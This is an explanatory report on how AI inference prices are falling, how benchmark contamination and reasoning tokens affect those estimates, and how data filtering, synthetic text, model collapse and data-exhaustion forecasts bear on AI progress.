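Other forecasts have been vaguer. In November 2024 a16z expected costs to keep falling but said the rate "may slow down", which no outcome could contradict. In April 2026 Futurism's *The Horrible Economics of AI Are Starting to Come Crashing Down* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were looking to raise prices to reduce their losses, but gave no date. By August, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all cut or frozen their token prices within six weeks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, though a price rise could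 still come later.

The record of AI prices is very short. Epoch AI's measurements start in 2023, and the rate for earlier years is based on rougher evidence. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster tend to have larger forecast errors. Extrapolated far beyond the technologies they studied, that relationship would give AI prices a yearly volatility of about 2. A forecast based on three past yearly changes would then typically be off by a factor of nearly 40 only two years ahead. The price would probably still fall, but a company could not plan a budget around the central forecast.

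### Do the tests exaggerate the fall?

A cheap model may match an earlier model's score because its developers trained it on the test questions or very similar ones. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the tests Gundlach and colleagues used. Its audit had found that, for some tasks, leading models could reproduce the original solutions or exact details of the problem text, according to Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy*.

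Zhu could check nine older tests, and six showed patterns consistent with models having seen the questions. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated yearly fall in price from 40% to 29%. When the capability scores were taken at face value, leaving out the six tests reduced the estimated fall from 59% to 32%. Leaked questions could therefore explain a large part of Zhu's result, although models from different years may differ on those tests for other reasons.

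According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, the Epoch AI report calls the practice "benchmark-maxxing" and accepts that it affects the results, but the practice cannot explain the whole fall. Epoch AI's earlier data, which include Chatbot Arena, support this. Chatbot Arena asks people to choose the better of two chatbots' answers, so there is no answer key to memorise. The price of matching GPT-4 there fell from $37.50 to $0.07 per million tokens between March 2023 and October 2024. Developers can tune a model to please such judges, but that alone probably doesn't explain a fall of more than 500-fold.

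### Longer answers and bigger bills

Newer "reasoning" models write many more tokens before they answer, so a task can cost more even when the price per token falls. Epoch AI therefore left these models out of its March 2025 estimates. For other models, it compared the price per token with the cost of running the test. The gap was largest where the price per token fell 400-fold a year and the cost of running the test fell 200-fold. The later estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and by Roodman and Bye include the number of tokens used, so they account for longer answers.

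The objection is stronger for people who always want the best model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. When they held cost constant, scores on the science test improved about half as fast.

Part of that rise may be because AI systems are doing harder tasks. A system that completes a task that would take a person a week can use more tokens than one that answers a short question and still cost less than the person. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, capped the cost of AI at various fractions of the human cost and found that, under each cap, the length of tasks AI could complete doubled about every three months. The comparison may be biased in AI's favour, because AI systems may be completing the cheaper tasks of a given length.

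Total spending rises whenever use grows faster than the price falls, so a price forecast cannot serve as a budget forecast. If the price per task falls 13-fold but a customer orders 20 times as many tasks, the customer pays 54% more. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending can grow like this while the price at fixed performance falls, since much of the money pays for training new models and for work that older models could not do.

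Customers also pay for more than the AI. Suppose each attempt at a task costs $3 for the AI and $5 for a person to check the result, and 80% of attempts succeed. A finished task then costs $8 / 0.8 = $10. If the AI became 100 times cheaper, a finished task would cost $6.29, and if the AI were free, it would cost $6.25. Reducing the cost further would require an AI that fails less often or needs less checking.

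## Does machine learning improve the quality of data?

Machine learning has improved the text that developers use to train language models, at least for small models. In a controlled test, a model trained on web pages chosen by a simple classifier needed between a third and a half as much training compute to match the scores of a model trained on a rival data set. Text written by AI systems also helps, mainly when developers mix it with human text or can check it automatically. But the measurements cover too few years to support forecasts of further gains.

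### Measuring quality by its results

To compare the quality of two data sets, researchers train the same model on equal amounts of text from each. The data set that produces the better model has the higher quality, at least for the abilities they test. Reading a sample of pages is a poor way to judge training data, because people's opinions of a page are a weak guide to its value for training.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a standard benchmark. Every participant uses the same model design and training settings and changes only the data. The finished model is then scored on 53 tests. The main score is the average of 22 of them, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect score.

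Comparing a gain in test scores with progress in hardware requires converting the gain into compute. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, so doubling the tokens for a model of fixed size doubles the compute. Li and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters on their own data set, DCLM-Baseline, and on FineWeb-Edu, another public set of filtered web pages.

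| Score | FineWeb-Edu, 140 billion tokens | FineWeb-Edu, 280 billion tokens | DCLM-Baseline, 140 billion tokens | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main score (22 tests) | 38.7 | 41.9 | 44.1 | 3.2-fold |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 26.3 | 37.3 | 38.3 | 2.1-fold |
| All 53 tests | 22.1 | 24.5 | 25.0 | 2.3-fold |

The last column is an estimate. On the main score, doubling the FineWeb-Edu tokens added 3.2 points, and DCLM-Baseline was 5.4 points ahead at equal size. If each further doubling added another 3.2 points, closing the gap would take 5.4 / 3.2 = 1.7 doublings, or 3.2 times as much compute. Even without that assumption, DCLM-Baseline cuts the compute needed by more than half, because it beat FineWeb-Edu on all three scores with half as many tokens.

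If the price-performance of chips grows by 32% a year, a saving of 2.1- to 3.2-fold is equivalent to 2.7 to 4.2 years of hardware progress. But a developer can switch from one data set to the other only once.

### Filtering web pages

Li and colleagues built DCLM-Baseline in four steps:

1. They started with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, using only pages collected before 2023.
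2. They removed spam and other poor pages with hand-written rules, and then removed duplicates.
3. They trained a small classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were good examples, consisting of answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. The other half were random web pages.
4. The classifier scored each remaining document by the words and pairs of words in it, and they kept the top 10%.

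This left 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the original text.

The choice of filter matters a great deal. In tests on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, adding the classifier to hand-written rules raised the main score from 27.5 to 30.2. Three of the other six filters lowered the score, including one that favoured pages with many links from other sites. The score also depends on the good examples used to train the classifier. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 with a classifier that had learned from the instructions and Reddit posts, but only 35.7 with one that had learned from Wikipedia. The score with RefinedWeb, a data set that relies on hand-written rules, was 36.9.

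Leaked test questions probably do not explain the gain. Li and colleagues removed passages that matched questions in two of the tests and retrained the model. Its scores rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7 on MMLU and from 77.9 to 78.4 on a test of common sense.

Li and colleagues' best-known result is less reliable. A 7-billion-parameter model trained mostly on DCLM-Baseline scored 63.7 on MMLU, close to the 66.2 scored by Meta's Llama 3 8B, and took 6.6 times less compute to train. But Meta used a different training recipe and has not published its data, so nobody can tell how much of the reduction in compute came from the data. Li and colleagues also added code and mathematics to the training data, and say that models trained on DCLM-Baseline do less well in those subjects.

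Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, compares OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, with Grok 4. OLMo roughly matches Grok 4 on several tests with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, which the report attributes to data curation alone. The two models differ in much more than their data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of curation.

It is unknown whether the controlled result holds for the largest models. Data sets that did well with small models usually did well with larger ones too. Results at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results at 400 million and 0.98 with results at 2.8 billion. But training Grok 4 took about 45,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the table above.

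### Writing new training text

Developers can also have a language model write new pages instead of choosing among existing ones. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages in clear, Wikipedia-like English or as questions and answers. In the other, it wrote new textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. The researchers trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted human text.

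| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| One-third rewritten pages, two-thirds web pages | Same accuracy with 5 to 10 times less training, given enough data |
| Rewritten pages only | No faster |
| One-third textbooks, two-thirds web pages | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two-thirds textbooks, one-third web pages | Worse |
| Textbooks only | Much worse |

Kang and colleagues measured their 5- to 10-fold saving against unfiltered web pages, so it is not directly comparable with the saving from DCLM-Baseline. Rewriting messy pages in clear English has some of the same benefits as filtering, so a developer who already filters well would probably gain less.

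The saving also excludes the computation needed to write the synthetic text. A model uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 7-billion-parameter model needs about 14 billion operations to write a token and roughly as many to read the matching part of the original page. Training a 1-billion-parameter model takes 6 billion operations per token. If one-third of the training text is synthetic, writing it adds 5 to 9 billion operations per training token, which would reduce a 5- to 10-fold saving to about 2- to 6-fold unless the developer reused the text for other models. For a 70-billion-parameter model, writing would add only 1% to 2% to the training computation, but Kang and colleagues' projections suggest that larger models benefit less from synthetic text.

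*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) shows that rewriting text can still help after good filtering. In its experiments, models with up to 2 billion parameters received a tenth of the usual amount of text, all from DCLM-Baseline, which was about 4 billion tokens for the largest model. Adding rewritten versions of this text was worth 5.2 times as much fresh text as repeating it. Rewriting therefore gets more out of scarce text, but it does not by itself save compute, because the model still has to train on the rewritten versions.

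The research is not settled, but developers are already using rewritten text. According to *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper from a data-curation company, xAI and the Chinese team behind the Kimi models are among those that have spent heavily on it.

Synthetic data works best where a computer can check it. A model can attempt a programming problem many times, and the developer can keep the attempts that pass a set of tests. The tests add information the model did not have, because a faulty program fails however plausible it looks. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites an estimate that reasoning training for DeepSeek's R1 model used tens of millions of tokens of human-written material but produced trillions of tokens of training data. Nobody has an equally reliable check for an essay or a piece of legal advice. Developers can ask another model to judge such work, but it may make the same mistakes as the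 model that wrote it.

### Training on a model's own output

AI-written text also enters training data by accident, because developers collect pages from a web that contains more and more of it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models get worse when each one trains on the output of the one before, an effect called model collapse.

When models train on text written by other models, rare material disappears first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions an obscure fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If every model trains only on 1,000 documents from the previous one, a lost fact cannot return, and the chance that it has disappeared reaches 73% after five generations. Real models lose information faster because they also make mistakes in learning the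 frequencies. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) replied that developers do not throw away their old data. If the original documents stay in the training set, the obscure fact cannot disappear. In their simple regression model, when new data replace old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the error after ten generations is ten times the error after the first. When the data accumulate instead, generation n adds only 1/n² as much error as the first. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … stays below 1.65, so the total error levels off.

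Later work supports the distinction but adds conditions. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain mathematical assumptions, and that stability also depends on how good the first model is and how much real data remains. It also cites evidence that biased sample selection can speed up collapse, so a filter that favours typical pages could make the problem worse.

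*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one study that found collapse even in mixtures of real and synthetic data, and another that argued accumulating data only delays it. Researchers disagree partly because they define "collapse" differently. Some use it for models that get steadily worse until they are useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it for a model that does much worse than one trained on the same amount of real data. A model whose error levels off at 1.64 times the original has not collapsed in the first sense but may have in the second.

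The amount of real data needed to prevent collapse is also unsettled. A study by Yasser Roudi and colleagues, described in Live Science's *How can we prevent AI models from cannibalizing themselves*, found that a single real data point can be enough. The result applies to simple statistical models such as the bell curve, and a language model can lose far more information. *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulates a more realistic case, in which people keep adding real text but AI systems add synthetic text faster.

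Live Science reported in May 2026 that nobody had yet seen collapse in an AI system in public use. Kang and colleagues found no damage from one round of training on rewritten pages, but mixtures with textbooks showed some of the patterns that theories of collapse predict. Developers who keep their older human text and control how much synthetic text they add therefore have little reason to expect sudden failure. A gradual loss of rare knowledge is harder to rule out because average test scores could hide it.

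### Forecasts of running out of text

Synthetic text matters more if human text is running out. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI made the best-known forecast of when that would happen. It is also the only long-run forecast about training data that can be checked against what happened. They estimated how much high-quality text existed and how fast training sets were growing, then calculated when training sets would need all of it. Extrapolating the growth of data sets gave a median date of mid-2024, with a 90% interval from mid-2023 to autumn 2025. A second method, based on growth in compute, gave early 2024.

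The forecast of demand was good. By 2024 the largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens, about as much as the estimated supply of high-quality text, and Llama 3 used 15 trillion. But developers did not run out, because the estimate of supply was far too low. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, revised it:

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Usable text | About 10 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion tokens |
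| Main source | Web pages and curated text such as books and papers, in roughly equal parts | Carefully filtered web pages |
| Repeated use of the same text | Not counted | Counted |
| Median date | 2024 | 2028 |
| Range | 2023 to 2025 (90%) | 2026 to 2032 (80%) |

Two findings account for most of the change in the estimated supply of text. Filtered web pages were at least as good as curated text, which raised the estimate fivefold. Models could also train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised it another two- to fivefold. Li and colleagues' experiments support the first finding. Adding Wikipedia, books, papers and code to C4, an older web data set, raised the main score by 2.2 points, but adding them to DCLM-Baseline lowered it by 1.2 points.

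A 30-fold change in supply moved the date by only about four years because demand was growing exponentially. At the revised paper's growth rate of 2.4-fold a year, data sets become 30 times larger in 3.9 years. The 2022 paper had warned that its authors did not understand data quality and data efficiency well enough to make detailed forecasts. Yet its intervals for high-quality text were only about two years wide, so they did not allow for a mistake about which text was usable.

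The time predicted by the revised forecast is only now arriving. TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* reports that Elon Musk said in January 2025 that AI companies had used up human knowledge for training "basically last year". That would fit the 2022 forecast, but Musk gave no figures. Stanford HAI notes that other leading researchers have made similar claims, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of the data sets for several of their largest models. Outsiders therefore cannot check the claims directly.

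Training compute gives an indirect check on when the text will run out. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that there is enough text for a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP if developers choose the most efficient balance between model size and data. Grok 4 used about a hundredth of that compute. If the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold a year from July 2025, it will reach the limit in mid-2028, in line with the revised median. But developers often train smaller models on more text than this balance requires, because smaller models are cheaper to run. If they used five times as much text as the balance requires, the text would run out in 2027.

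Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, forecasts that human-written text may run out before 2030 but that data in general will not. Images, video and sound might increase the supply tenfold. With data sets growing 2.7-fold a year, that would allow another 2.3 years of growth, if models learn as much from such material as from text.

A worldwide date also doesn't show differences between languages. Stan (2026), in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content and that Beijing plans to build national AI data sets by 2028. If the same share applied to the 300 trillion usable tokens, about 4 trillion would be Chinese, roughly a quarter of the number used to train Llama 3.

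Strict filtering makes the shortage worse. A developer who wanted 15 trillion tokens from DCLM-Baseline would have to use every page about four times.

### Why there is no long trend to extend

To measure a trend in data quality, researchers would have to train the same model on the best data set of each year. Li and colleagues' tests come closest, with models of about 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens from each data set:

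| Data set | Released | Main score |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | 34.2 |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | 36.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2024 | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | 44.1 |

The score rose by 2.7 points in about four years and then by 7.2 points in one year. Four data sets are too few to establish a trend, and Li and colleagues built both the test and the data set that scored highest on it. The table also covers only public data, and the leading companies keep their training sets secret and may have had better ones for years.

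A forecaster also cannot build a trend by multiplying the gains from separate studies. Villalobos and colleagues cite a study in which better selection had the same effect as about 20% more data, while Kang and colleagues report savings of up to 10-fold. Each study starts from a different baseline, and several of the methods remove the same bad text. Adding a separate allowance for better data to a forecast of effective compute would count some gains twice, because Epoch AI's estimate of algorithmic progress already includes them.

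Some forecasters expect better AI to produce better data, which would then produce better AI. The evidence for this is weak where nobody can check the output automatically. Li and colleagues' simple word-based classifier beat a filter that asked a language model to judge each page, and Kang and colleagues found that generators larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily write better training text. The case is stronger in mathematics and programming, because a better model can solve harder problems and an automatic check can confirm the answers. Even there, nobody has published a yearly rate of improvement that a forecaster could extend.
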